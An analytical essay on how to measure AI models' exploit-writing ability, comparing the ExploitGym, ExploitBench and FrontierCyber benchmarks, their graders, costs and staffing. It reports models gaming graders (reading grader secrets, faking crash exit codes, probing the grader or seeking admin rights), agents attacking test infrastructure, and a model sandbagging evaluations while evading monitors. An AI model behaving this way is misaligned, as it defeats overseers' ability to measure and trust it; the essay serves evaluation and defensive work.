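A tester can't rely on a model's claim that its exploit worked, because the claim may be wrong. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model writes a small program to test the target. The program crashes because of a memory error in its own code, but the model attributes the crash to the target. A grader that checks only for a crash then credits the model with finding a vulnerability that exists only in the test program.

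The model may also cheat by attacking the benchmark's own software. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this may be easier than solving the task. Evidence of success should therefore come from the target, and only a successful exploit should be able to produce it.

The tester must also make sure the target has no legitimate way to produce the evidence. Wang and colleagues left some programs out of ExploitGym for this reason, including mruby, which runs Ruby scripts and lets them use the system's files or command line. A model could have obtained the flag with a line of ordinary script.

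### How the evidence changes the target

In ExploitGym's tasks on browser engines and ordinary programs, only an administrator can read the flag. Wang and colleagues install a small helper program that runs with administrator rights and prints the flag. The target never starts this helper in normal use, so a model that submits the right flag has made the target do something it shouldn't.

The helper gives every exploit a convenient last step that doesn't exist on real computers. This probably doesn't make the tasks much easier, because code that can start one program can usually start others. In a complete browser, though, the process sandbox would block this step.

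ExploitBench changes its target more. Lee and Brumley add about 1,000 lines of code to the d8 builds used for grading, including functions that a script can call to prove what it can do. Extra code can change the memory layout, and a model could attack the new functions. The model gets copies of the altered builds to practise on, so the changes shouldn't cause unexpected failures during grading. However, an exploit tuned to these builds might need adjusting to work on an ordinary d8. A tester can check this by running the finished exploit on an unaltered build and looking for an effect outside the program, such as a new file.

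### ExploitGym's flag and judges

A captured flag proves that unauthorised code ran, but not which vulnerability let it run. Wang and colleagues use AI judges to determine this. Each judge reads the transcript of the attempt, the exploit, the description of the vulnerability and the input that triggers it. The judges see only attempts that captured the flag, so they can't mistake a failed exploit for a successful one. They can still credit an exploit that used the wrong vulnerability, or deny credit to one that used the right one.

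Mythos Preview captured 226 flags to GPT-5.5's 210, a lead of 8%. After judging, 157 of Mythos Preview's flags and 120 of GPT-5.5's counted as successes, which widened the lead to 31%. The flag count is the better measure of whether a model can break into an old program by any route, while the success count is more useful to a developer who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is.

To test the judges, two members of the team labelled 58 of these attempts by hand and found that the model had used the intended vulnerability in 30 of them. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, matched the human label on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, matched it on 56 and wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated flaws in the other two.

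For most of the models, both judges ruled on every flag, and people settled the 19 of 313 cases where they disagreed. Only the Claude judge ruled on attempts by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In the audit, that judge had accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits, or 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be above 20%, which would make around 20 of the successes wrong but still leave Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5.

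GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 also judged their own attempts. Wang and colleagues don't break the audit down by model, so readers can't tell whether either model judged its own attempts more leniently.

### ExploitBench's sixteen checks

ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) divides exploitation into 16 stages in five tiers and checks each stage automatically, without a flag file or a judge.

| Tier | Checks | What the model has to show | How the grader confirms it |
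|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | A build that records which lines ran |
| Triggering | 3 | Its input makes the vulnerable version fail | The same input on the vulnerable and repaired versions |
| Primitives inside V8's sandbox | 4 | It can find, read or change objects in V8's heap | Random values that the exploit must find or change |
| Primitives outside it | 5 | It can do the same elsewhere in the process | Random values outside the sandbox, and the real locations of parts of the process |
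| Control | 2 | It can redirect the program and run its own code | A random destination, and a random label that JavaScript can't set |

The upper three tiers work like asking someone who claims to have opened a safe to read out a number you just put inside. The grader picks new random values and rearranges memory for each round, so an answer from an earlier round is useless. It sends its results through a separate channel, because a model could otherwise pass by printing the expected text. After each submission, the model learns only which checks it has passed.

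Lee and Brumley found and blocked two ways to cheat in early versions. A script could use d8's file functions to read the grader's secrets from disk, or exit with the code that normally indicates a crash.

The paper describes the final check in two ways. In one passage, the exploit's code has to give the engine's main thread a random name, while in another it only has to print a random name. Naming the thread is much better evidence that the exploit worked, because JavaScript has no function for doing that. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should therefore check which version the published code uses.

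### An exploit that works four times in five

Many exploits work only some of the time. Lee and Brumley run each submission in three rounds and give credit for a stage only if it succeeds in all three. If the rounds are independent, an exploit that works 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of passing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

But the model can submit as often as it likes and keeps any credit it earns. If it submits the same exploit five times, the chance that every submission fails is 0.49^5, or about 3%, so the exploit earns credit about 97% of the time.

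| How often the exploit works | One submission, all three rounds must pass | Five submissions, one must pass all three rounds | One submission, any round is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 49% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 97% | 99% |
| 95% | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last column is there because one sentence in the paper is confusing. Lee and Brumley write that a stage must pass every round, but also that "rounds are combined by union", which would normally mean that one good round is enough. The difference is large for a weak exploit. Elsewhere they say plainly that all three rounds must agree, so "union" probably refers to how the grader combines separate submissions.

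The rule intentionally denies credit to some unreliable exploits, but with unlimited submissions it excludes far fewer than it seems to. Fifty submissions would give even the exploit that works 20% of the time about a one-in-three chance of credit. The three rounds are therefore a poor measure of reliability, though they are good at catching exploits that contain a fixed address, which fail however often the model submits them.

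Google measures reliability more directly in its contests for human researchers. According to CyberMaterial's *googles v8ctf cyber challenge*, a v8CTF exploit has to succeed at least 80% of the time and finish within five minutes. Under an older version of its kernelCTF rules, Google automatically reran each submitted exploit and paid a $10,000 bonus if it captured the flag in 90% of runs. On the target with experimental mitigations, an exploit had to succeed in 70% of runs to qualify. One of those mitigations is probabilistic, so an exploit that succeeded only occasionally would not show that the researcher had defeated it.

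A tester of AI models could do the same by switching the model off and running its final exploit 100 times on fresh targets. If the exploit's true success rate were 80%, the measured rate would usually fall between 72% and 88%. Readers would learn much more from a published success rate than from a pass or fail.

### What ExploitBench's audit found

After the experiments, Lee and Brumley used a program to search the records of 615 attempts for signs of cheating. It found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, either leaked or guessed, and none of them earned credit. In 19 other cases a model had searched for information about the grader or tried to get administrator rights, and in two more it had tried to write files outside its workspace. The container blocked the attempts to get administrator rights or write outside the workspace, and none of the 21 cases led to credit.

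Most of this probably wasn't deliberate cheating. The typical fixed address was 0x12345678, which looks like a placeholder, and some of the requests for administrator rights were attempts to install software, which developers do routinely. So the audit is better evidence that the grader rejects sloppy work than that it would withstand a determined attack.

The audit also seems to cover only part of the experiment. Nine models making three attempts at each of 41 bugs would give 1,107 attempts in the main arm. Five models would give 615, the figure reported, and Lee and Brumley don't say which attempts they included. If they left out Mythos Preview, the audit missed the model most likely to be able to fool the grader.

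Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the tester tells an agent to cheat and gives it a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent can't break the benchmark within that budget, and solving the tasks costs less, other models' scores probably reflect real solutions. They also recommend hiding random strings where an honest model has no reason to look. If one turns up in a model's work, the tester should distrust the score.

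### The dispute over judges

Lee and Brumley object to AI judges because a judge may rule differently on the same evidence on different days, and judges have different biases. This matters more if a developer uses the benchmark to train a model, since inconsistent rulings would reward the model partly at random. The 19 disagreements in ExploitGym show that the problem is real but not very large.

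Lee and Brumley also object to ExploitGym's helper program, because an exploit that overwrites memory and one that finds a leftover debugging function can both start it and would get the same score. ExploitBench's final check accepts only code running on the thread where a page's JavaScript runs. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that this check works only for V8 and rejects some real exploits, such as those that finish on another thread or by starting an existing program. They recommend ExploitGym's approach for counting how many bugs lead to any code execution.

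Wang and colleagues need a judge to tell which of an old program's flaws the model exploited. Lee and Brumley reply that checks like their own are "aligned by design" and need no judge. Their checks can confirm which stages of an exploit the model completed, but not which bug it used, so they could not detect that Astra had solved one task with a different vulnerability from the one it was given.

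A tester can catch many substitutions automatically by running the finished exploit on the repaired version of the target. If the exploit still works, it must have used another flaw. If it fails, the result is less clear, because the repair may have moved something in memory that the exploit depended on. A judge or an expert would then need to review only the unclear cases. ExploitBench already includes repaired versions for its crash checks, so this check would take little extra work.

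### Fast verification and the scale of exploit writing

A good automatic check also makes exploits easier to write. The security researcher Sean Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that exploit development could soon be limited by how much computing an organisation can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. He says this requires an AI agent that can search for a solution and verify it quickly and accurately, both without human help.

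Heelan tested this on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter in which one of his agents had found a zero-day. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 different exploits for it, across six combinations of defences and goals. When the goal was to open a command shell, his software waited for a network connection and sent the supposed shell a command to make one. QuickJS couldn't normally start a program or connect to anything, so a connection meant the exploit had worked.

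The argument is convincing for small programs that an attacker can run on their own machine. Heelan notes that the engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS, so his experiment doesn't show that the same approach works on them. The experiment is also less informative about attacks on live networks, where one wrong move may get the attacker noticed and removed, and checking beforehand can't eliminate that risk.

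ExploitBench grades a submission in between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The model can use the result to decide what to try next, so the grader helps the model as well as measuring its success. This is realistic if an attacker could make the same check on a copy of the target. But detailed results for 16 stages are more help than most attackers get, so a tester who wants to know how the model does without them would need to hide them until the end.

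### Full chains and untouched phones

A full exploit chain passes through several programs with different permissions. To check each stage as ExploitBench does, a tester would have to add code to the page process, the browser process and the kernel, and the target would then no longer be the release that people use. An ordinary iPhone rejects altered system software, so the tester can't add this code there at all. The tester could install an app to watch for an attack, but the sandbox that keeps malicious apps from inspecting the system would restrict that app too.

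The tester can instead leave the software unmodified and put secrets behind its boundaries. On a laptop, for example, the tester could place one secret in a file that the user can read but a web page can't. Recovering it would show that an attack had got past the browser's confinement. Recovering a second secret, from a file that only an administrator can read, would show that the attack had also got past the limits on the user's account. However, this method doesn't show how the attack obtained a secret. A flaw that let a page read files would reveal the first one without any of the attacker's code running outside the sandbox.

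Irregular uses secrets like these in FrontierCyber, both as flags and as markers of partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name. A browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning during a browser attack, the model probably got information from outside the browser. That suggests a new vulnerability, even if the model never reaches its goal.

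The tester has to rule out other ways the model could have seen the app's name, such as a tool for operating the phone that lists its apps. The tester also needs access to the model's reasoning. If the name doesn't appear there, that doesn't show the exploit failed, because a model could read the list of apps without mentioning that one. The app should do as little as possible, because every installed app gives an attacker something else to try.

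Apple has gone further and built a check into the iPhones it sells. Target Flags, announced for November 2025, let outside researchers prove what their exploits can do when they claim a reward. Each time the phone starts, it chooses random values and stores them where any program can read them. The researcher makes the vulnerable program or the kernel use one of these values, for example as an address to read from, which causes a crash and records the value in the crash log. Depending on how the value appears, the log can show that the researcher controlled a register (a small store inside the processor), could read or write at a chosen address, or could redirect the program.

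Another of Apple's flags is an entry in the database that records which apps may use private data. The entry grants no permissions and only shows that somebody has changed the database. Flags like this barely alter the target, and since every customer's device has them, the test device doesn't differ from a customer's.

Target Flags would suit AI tests on unmodified iPhones if used with some care. Any program can crash itself with the right value, as Apple's sample code does, so the grader has to confirm that the crash happened in the vulnerable program, not in one the model wrote. A crash also ends the attack, so the tester might have to run the exploit once to produce the log and again to see whether the whole chain reaches its goal. Apple also counts redirecting a program as code execution, whereas ExploitBench treats it as the stage before code execution.

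### When an expert has to look

People remain involved even with these flags. SecurityWeek quotes Apple as saying that it can verify the flags "programmatically", but according to Apple's guidelines an engineer confirms each report before the researcher hears about a reward. Somebody has to decide whether a crash could plausibly lead to a real attack, and Apple generally doesn't pay for certain kinds of crash that rarely do. For parts of the system without Target Flags, Apple requires a detailed written analysis.

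In AI tests, experts are most needed when the model has found something but not captured the flag. Irregular gives partial credit for discovering a real vulnerability or building a primitive, and has experts review any transcript or unfinished exploit chain that needs interpretation. An AI scoring agent, which Irregular calibrates against expert grades, helps read the material, but Irregular still requires the flag as proof of a full solution.

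An expert needs to review a zero-day even when the model captures the flag. There is no known patch or earlier report to compare it with, so the expert has to work out what the flaw is and whether it is in the product or in the test equipment. They should also check that nobody has already reported it. Google's kernelCTF has a similar requirement for human researchers, who must capture the flag and explain their exploit step by step to be paid.

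Experts can't always tell whether an exploit used the intended vulnerability. Wang and colleagues chose 59 attempts for their audit of the judges but dropped one because both reviewers were unsure, even after seeing the whole record.

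## What the targets and the runs cost

Before the first run, the tester pays for engineering work, compiled builds, and any phones or licences. An expensive target can be good value if the tester uses it for years. Each round of testing then adds the cost of model use, computing, device time and expert review. Attacking a browser can cost tens of thousands of dollars even if the browser is free to download.

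### Building the targets

ExploitBench has a fairly small codebase. Lee and Brumley wrote about 2,600 lines for the server that gives the model its tools, 1,300 for the program that runs the attempts, and 1,000 that they added to d8. A script generates the files for each container image from a bug's identifier. Lee and Brumley say on the benchmark's website that adding a bug takes little work, because the script can start from the code change that fixed it.

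Each image takes up about 80 GB uncompressed because it holds V8's source code and nine builds of the engine, so all 41 need about 3.3 TB of disk space. Downloading one image for the first time transfers about 65 GB, so the full set could require up to 2.7 TB of downloads. One large disk can hold all the images, but a tester who spreads the runs over several machines needs copies on each.

ExploitGym took more sifting, because Wang and colleagues had to discard more than half of their candidate V8 bugs and simplify each kernelCTF exploit.

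FrontierCyber, which includes racks of physical phones, took Irregular six months to build. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* calls the result version 1.0 of the design, so the work was not over. The cost depends on how many people were involved. Five engineers at an assumed $20,000 a month each would cost $600,000 over the six months.

### ExploitBench: $25,000 or $36,000

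Lee and Brumley report the average cost of one attempt, which they call an episode. The last column below is the main-arm average multiplied by 123 (three attempts at each of 41 bugs).

| Model | Average, main arm | Average with coaching | 123 attempts, main arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $203.93 | $298.59 | $25,083 |
| GPT-5.5 | $51.40 | $66.86 | $6,322 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $35.45 | $52.62 | $4,360 |
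| Claude Opus 4.7 | $29.56 | $45.78 | $3,636 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $28.04 | $20.02 | $3,449 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.81 | $2.75 | $100 |

People often quote a higher price for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives $36,428 for 122 episodes. That is the cost of the coached arm, since it matches 122 episodes at the coached average of $298.59. (One bug had only two coached attempts, so the total is 122 rather than 123.) The main arm, which produced the headline result of 18 exploited bugs, cost about $11,000 less. The coached arm cost 46% more per episode and produced two fewer complete exploits, although Mythos Preview got past V8's sandbox on more bugs.

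Both totals are estimates. Anthropic ran its own models on its own computers, and Lee and Brumley based the Mythos Preview costs on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with selected organisations, rather than on actual bills. The totals cover only model use and exclude servers, storage and staff.

The Decoder puts GPT-5.5 in Codex at about $3,075 for 123 episodes, or $25 per episode, while Lee and Brumley's paper gives $10. The higher figure probably comes from a coached Codex run that the website lists but the paper leaves out. Price comparisons therefore depend heavily on the software. Mythos Preview cost four times as much as GPT-5.5 when both ran in Lee and Brumley's software, 12 times as much in The Decoder's comparison, and 20 times as much as GPT-5.5 in uncoached Codex.

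Codex was cheaper partly because it manages the model's context (the text the model rereads at each step) and lets the model stop early. Lee and Brumley also found that connecting directly to the model providers, rather than through an intermediary service, halved the cost without changing the scores. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, and an attempt resends much of the same text at every turn. The direct connection preserved this discount, which the intermediary service they tried did not.

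Mythos Preview's main arm cost about $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs it exploited. GPT-5.5 in uncoached Codex cost about $1,230 in total and exploited one bug. One success is too few for a reliable estimate, but the two may differ much less in cost per exploited bug than in total cost.

ExploitBench offers only weak support for The Decoder's suggestion that OpenAI could close the performance gap by spending more on computing. In Lee and Brumley's software, coaching raised GPT-5.5's average cost by 30% and helped the model build more primitives inside V8's sandbox, but the model still produced no complete exploit.

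### ExploitGym: about $31,000 for one attempt at each task

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task in ExploitGym, so attempting all 898 tasks once cost about $31,000. Wang and colleagues give no dollar figure for Mythos Preview. Their estimates for the other models, with defences off, imply these totals.

| Model | Average per task | 898 tasks | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
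| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | $31,000 | 120 | $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | $22,800 | 54 | $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | $19,500 | 15 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | $8,100 | 12 | $680 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | $5,700 | 4 | $1,430 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | $3,100 | 7 | $440 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most to run but the least per success. Its successful attempts averaged $22.99, less than its overall average, because a model can stop once it succeeds but may otherwise continue until the time limit. So about nine-tenths of the $31,000 was spent on attempts that didn't count as successes. Opus 4.7 was cheap to run mainly because it gave up early.

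Renting servers costs far less than using the model. GPT-5.5 spent about 70 minutes on each task, or roughly 1,045 hours in total. Wang and colleagues limited each agent to four processor cores. One type of server they rented had 96 cores, so it could run up to 24 agents at once if the targets themselves needed little processing power, and finish the whole benchmark in about 44 hours. At an assumed $10 an hour, that would cost $440, or 1.4% of the model bill. The server would have to rent for more than $700 an hour to cost as much as the model.

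### Device time on phones

Software targets are easy to copy. According to Lee and Brumley, a tester with enough access to the models could finish an arm of ExploitBench, more than 1,100 attempts, in a few hours. In practice memory may run short first: the maintainers of a later port of Lee and Brumley's benchmark advise limiting the number of parallel runs to suit the computer. Phones are much slower to test because the tester has to buy each extra one. A tester can estimate how long a round will take with this formula:

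device time = tasks × trials × (run time + reset time) ÷ number of devices

Suppose a tester has ten phones and wants to run 20 phone tasks five times each, with each run lasting 24 hours and each reset taking half an hour. The round takes 20 × 5 × 24.5 ÷ 10 = 245 hours, or about ten days. Testing an older model alongside the new one, so that both face the same version snapshot, doubles this to about 20 days unless the tester buys more phones.

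Resets take only 2% of the time here. If each run lasted two hours instead, the round would take 25 hours and resets would take 20% of that, so speeding up resets matters more in tests with short runs.

The formula assumes that every phone is always busy. If one phone breaks at the start, the other nine complete 99 runs in 11 turns each, and the last run takes another day. The round then takes 294 hours instead of the 272 that the formula gives for nine phones. The delay is longer when tasks need a particular model of phone. If half the tasks work only on one model and the tester has two of those phones, those tasks alone take 10 × 5 × 24.5 ÷ 2 = 612.5 hours, or nearly 26 days, and the other eight phones are idle for most of that time.

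A tester can use the same numbers to decide whether to rent virtual phones. The round uses 2,450 device-hours. Ten physical phones at an assumed $1,000 each cost $10,000, or about $4 per device-hour if they are used for one round and 80 cents if they last for five. A virtual phone service that charges less than the applicable rate is cheaper on equipment alone. Physical phones also need a rack and someone to look after it, but some tasks require them because they depend on hardware that virtual phones lack.

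### Model spending against target spending

The next table compares the cost of building a target with the cost of using it. The building costs are illustrative and assume $20,000 per engineer per month, with three months of work for V8, six for the kernel and 12 for the phones. Server time is again $10 an hour, and the phones cost $1,000 each.

| Test | Building | Equipment | Model use per round | Rounds until model use costs more than the target |
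|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 V8 bugs, three attempts each, Mythos Preview | $60,000 | Under $500 per round | $25,100 | 3 |
| 193 kernel bugs, one attempt each, GPT-5.5 | $120,000 | About $100 per round | $6,700 | 18 |
| 20 phone tasks, five 24-hour attempts each | $240,000 | $10,000 for the phones | $71,000 | 4 |

The kernel figure uses GPT-5.5's average cost across all of ExploitGym, because Wang and colleagues do not give a separate one for kernel tasks. The phone figure assumes that a model runs for 24 hours at GPT-5.5's ExploitGym rate of about $30 an hour. A newer model could cost much more or less.

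For browser engines, model spending soon becomes the main cost. If a developer tests each new model with three attempts per bug, total model spending would pass the cost of construction in the third round. For kernels, construction remains the main cost for longer because the attempts in this example are short and each bug gets only one. With three attempts per bug, model spending would catch up after six rounds. For phones, construction is the largest cost at first, and later rounds are expensive because the runs are long. The phones themselves are a small part of the total cost, so a tester who is short of time should usually buy more of them.

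Model spending dominates most clearly when the target is a complete browser, because the tester can download the official release instead of building anything. OpenAI's test of Astra ran for 41 hours with up to 64 subagents. If all 64 had worked the whole time at $30 an hour each, the attempt would have cost about $79,000. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the cost, and the subagents were probably not all busy throughout, so the true figure could be very different. But running ten such attempts to estimate a success rate might cost several hundred thousand dollars.

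Expert review can also be a major expense. The Decoder reports that Lee read the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one. If each transcript took an hour to read at $125 an hour, reading 123 of them would cost about $15,400, more than half of what the model cost in the main arm. It is therefore worth putting substantial engineering work into automatic checks.

### How a small budget biases the result

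The easiest way to save money is to stop each attempt sooner, but this lowers some models' scores more than others. Mythos Preview's successful attempts in ExploitGym took 55 minutes on average, while Opus 4.6's took 18. A 30-minute limit would have removed many of Mythos Preview's successes and left Opus 4.6's score almost unchanged, so a tester would have underestimated both Mythos Preview and its lead over Opus 4.6.

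Wang and colleagues' standard two-hour limit seems to have been too short for Mythos Preview. The seven models together solved 190 different tasks within two hours. Mythos Preview solved 157 of them, GPT-5.5 added 29 and the others added four. Wang and colleagues then tried a six-hour limit, but only for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 because of the cost. These runs raised the total to 239. Opus 4.6 solved only about 15 tasks in six hours, so Mythos Preview must have solved at least 30 or so of the 49 additional tasks.

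The 239 is not Mythos Preview's own six-hour score, and some of the increase may be luck. If the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, Mythos Preview had a second chance at every task and would probably have solved a few more even without the extra time. But it was still solving more tasks well after the second hour, so the longer limit almost certainly helped.

Raising the time limit from two hours to six would less than triple the cost, because many attempts end early. If the 36% of GPT-5.5 attempts that reached the two-hour limit had all continued for another four hours at about $30 an hour, the cost would have risen from $31,000 to about $69,000. This is an upper estimate, since some of those attempts would have succeeded or stopped before six hours.

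Cutting the number of attempts also lowers scores. Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs in ExploitBench's main arm, typically succeeding in two of its three attempts at each. With one attempt per bug, the cost would have fallen from about $25,100 to $8,400, but the model would probably have exploited only around 12.

A spending limit per attempt introduces a different bias, because it gives fewer steps to models whose makers charge more. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead for this reason. With a $50 limit, Mythos Preview would have had about a quarter of its average spending and would probably have lost nearly all of its exploits, while Haiku 4.5 would never have come near the limit. A dollar limit makes sense for testing what an attacker could achieve with $50, but it is a poor way to find out the most that a model can do.

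A tester with little money should usually run fewer tasks and keep the long time limit. For example, running GPT-5.5 on 100 randomly chosen ExploitGym tasks with a six-hour limit would cost about $7,700, a quarter of the price of running the full benchmark with a two-hour limit. The score would be less precise, usually falling between 7% and 20% if the model could solve 13% of all the tasks. But a random sample is as likely to overstate the model's ability as to understate it, whereas a short time limit can only understate it.

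## Who can build and run these tests

A tester can buy phones, servers and model time, but also needs people who know what a realistic target contains and can recognise a broken test. The work covers several specialties, and someone who has exploited browsers for ten years may never have rebuilt a Linux kernel or recovered a phone that won't start.

### Where each skill enters the work

ExploitBench, for example, had a browser specialist as its first author. Seunghyun Lee had reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder. His co-author, David Brumley, works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, a security company.

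Lee and Brumley's grader relies on details of V8 that a good programmer from another field probably wouldn't know. They could treat renaming the engine's main thread as proof of an exploit because V8 names its background threads but never its main one. The grader also checks for memory faults, but some of these are normal, since V8 uses them to catch certain errors in WebAssembly code and then continues running. The grader has to pass those faults back to V8, or harmless code could crash the engine during a test.

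The same knowledge helps in interpreting the scores. A bug in V8's optimising compiler usually makes the engine produce wrong machine code without crashing, so sanitizers and crash checks tend to miss it. A model may therefore have triggered more of these bugs than the grader recorded.

Kernel specialists matter most before the first run. They choose the build options, check that an ordinary user can reach the vulnerability, and make sure no debugging option has changed how the kernel arranges memory. A mistake in any of these steps may make the task impossible for every model.

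Phone tests need someone who knows which defences the hardware, real or virtual, enforces. A tester who didn't know that Corellium's virtual iPhone 17 doesn't enforce memory tagging could wrongly report that an exploit had bypassed it. Physical phones also need someone who can tell a flat battery from damaged startup software and fix either problem.

The engineers who build the resets, networks and graders can know less about exploits, but they have to expect the model to attack these systems as well as the target, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Long runs, such as Astra's 41-hour browser test, also need people on duty to supervise.

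Reading transcripts may take the most time. Lee and Brumley's full experiment had 2,337 attempts. At an hour per transcript, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to read them all. Lee and Brumley mention only an automatic audit and spot checks by hand, though Lee did read all of Mythos Preview's transcripts. According to The Decoder, he found that the model had reproduced CVE-2024-0519 in one of them, which human researchers had failed to do for more than a year. The grader could record which stages the model had reached, but not that reproducing this vulnerability was unusual.

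Transcripts are also becoming harder to trust. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. Still, someone reading a transcript of a failed exploit can no longer assume that the failure reflects the model's full ability.

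Even people close to a benchmark can misread its stages. Bugcrowd announced that GPT-5.5 had escaped V8's sandbox on about half of the vulnerabilities, but Lee and Brumley's paper describes a real escape on only one. With coaching, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 of the 41 bugs (54%), and Bugcrowd probably mistook these for escapes.

### Supply and pay

Brumley writes in Bugcrowd's announcement that turning a crash into full control typically takes years of specialised training and practice. Job statistics rarely separate people with this skill from the much larger number who defend company networks, so it is hard to say how many have it.

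Exploit prices give a rough idea of what the skill is worth. Google's $10,000 reward for a V8 exploit covers about two weeks of work by an engineer who costs $20,000 a month. Finding the flaws as well takes much longer. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by Calif, a security firm that attacked V8 in 2026, estimates that top firms used to need six to 12 months of full-time work to get from a first discovery to a reliable exploit. That much work by one person would cost $120,000 to $240,000 at the same rate, and a team would cost several times as much. A developer that wants people with this skill to build tests has to compete with those firms to hire them.

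Developers are hiring. Cheng and colleagues end their account of the two exploit benchmarks by advertising jobs at Anthropic, including for offensive security researchers. Governments may find hiring harder. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme launched in December 2025, had brought in only ten employees by June 2026, though it had been recruiting cyber specialists for only a few weeks.

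### Who has reported tests on which targets

The dates in the table are when results were published, not when the tests were run. "None found" means that none of the tester's reports discussed so far describes such a test.

| Tester | Bare engine | Complete browser | Kernel | Virtual phone | Physical phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | September 2026 | September and November 2026 | None found | None of its own found |
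| Anthropic | May 2026 | Firefox without its sandbox, March 2026; "every major web browser", April 2026 | May 2026 | None found | None found |
| Irregular | In a browser with its content sandbox off, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | FrontierCyber, June 2026 |
| Universities | May 2026 | None found | May 2026 | None found | None found |
| Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers, UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |

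The organisations in the last row may well have published tests of their own, and universities have tested some of these organisations' models. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. ExploitBench also included two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. None of the four escaped V8's sandbox in ExploitBench. Neither benchmark included a model from Meta or xAI. The UK institute has compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that it found Mythos Preview somewhat better but much more expensive.

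Two entries in the table need caveats. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major browser and operating system when a user directed it to. That would be the broadest result in the table, but the company couldn't describe most of the evidence because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. Irregular lists physical phones among its targets, but doesn't say whether the up-to-date device on which Astra altered text messages was physical or virtual.

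University teams have kept to engines and kernels, which have public source code and which anyone can run on a server. They may lack the money or the access to models to work on other targets, but a lack of browser skill is a poor explanation in Lee's case.

### Hiring and contracting

A developer with its own specialists can test a model long before release and choose targets that outsiders wouldn't know about. For example, OpenAI built Sandbox Bench around the kinds of software it uses internally: language runtimes, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, which helps OpenAI decide what to strengthen first.

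The drawback is that the developer then chooses the target, runs the test and decides what to publish, so outsiders have to rely on its account, as they do with OpenAI's browser test.

A developer that lacks a rack of phones can hire a contractor that already has one. Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also works with governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. A contractor can run several companies' models on the same version snapshot, which the companies would struggle to arrange among themselves. It can also report findings that seem to conflict with its client's, as Irregular did on hardened targets.

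If several developers and governments use one contractor, however, they share its mistakes. When Irregular switches off a browser's sandbox or leaves out a type of phone, every client's results have the same gap. Irregular ran the environment containing the misconfigured network behind Anthropic's three break-ins. A contractor also needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. More firms are entering the field, including Wiz and Vals AI, which Axios says are developing benchmarks for similar attacks. Axios doesn't report whether either firm works on hardened browsers or phones.

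Contractors also build environments for training. Bugcrowd sells AI developers collections of real vulnerable programs on which a model can practise finding, exploiting and fixing flaws, with automatic feedback on each attempt. The company says that collecting vulnerable programs is easy, but that choosing the right tasks and writing graders a model can't cheat is hard. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in saying this, but Lee and Brumley had to block cheats in their early grader, which suggests that the difficulty is real.

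### Shared benchmarks

A public benchmark lets people who don't have a browser specialist use the work of one. Lee and Brumley published their code and containers, which include the tools and grader. A user can start a task by giving Codex or Claude Code a one-sentence instruction that names the container image. Lee and Brumley also published the transcripts for the publicly available models, so other researchers can check how those models got their scores. The release does not include Mythos Preview's transcripts.

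Developers can also train on a public benchmark. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench so that developers could use the same environment for training and evaluation, and they don't withhold any of its 41 bugs. Training a model on these bugs would probably improve its ExploitBench score more than its ability to attack other targets.

Bugcrowd has an interest in both testing models and training them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* quotes Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, describing the ExploitBench benchmark and the company's training environments as complementary, because the benchmark measures models and the environments improve them. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a developer that buys training from Bugcrowd and then does well on ExploitBench should disclose both facts.

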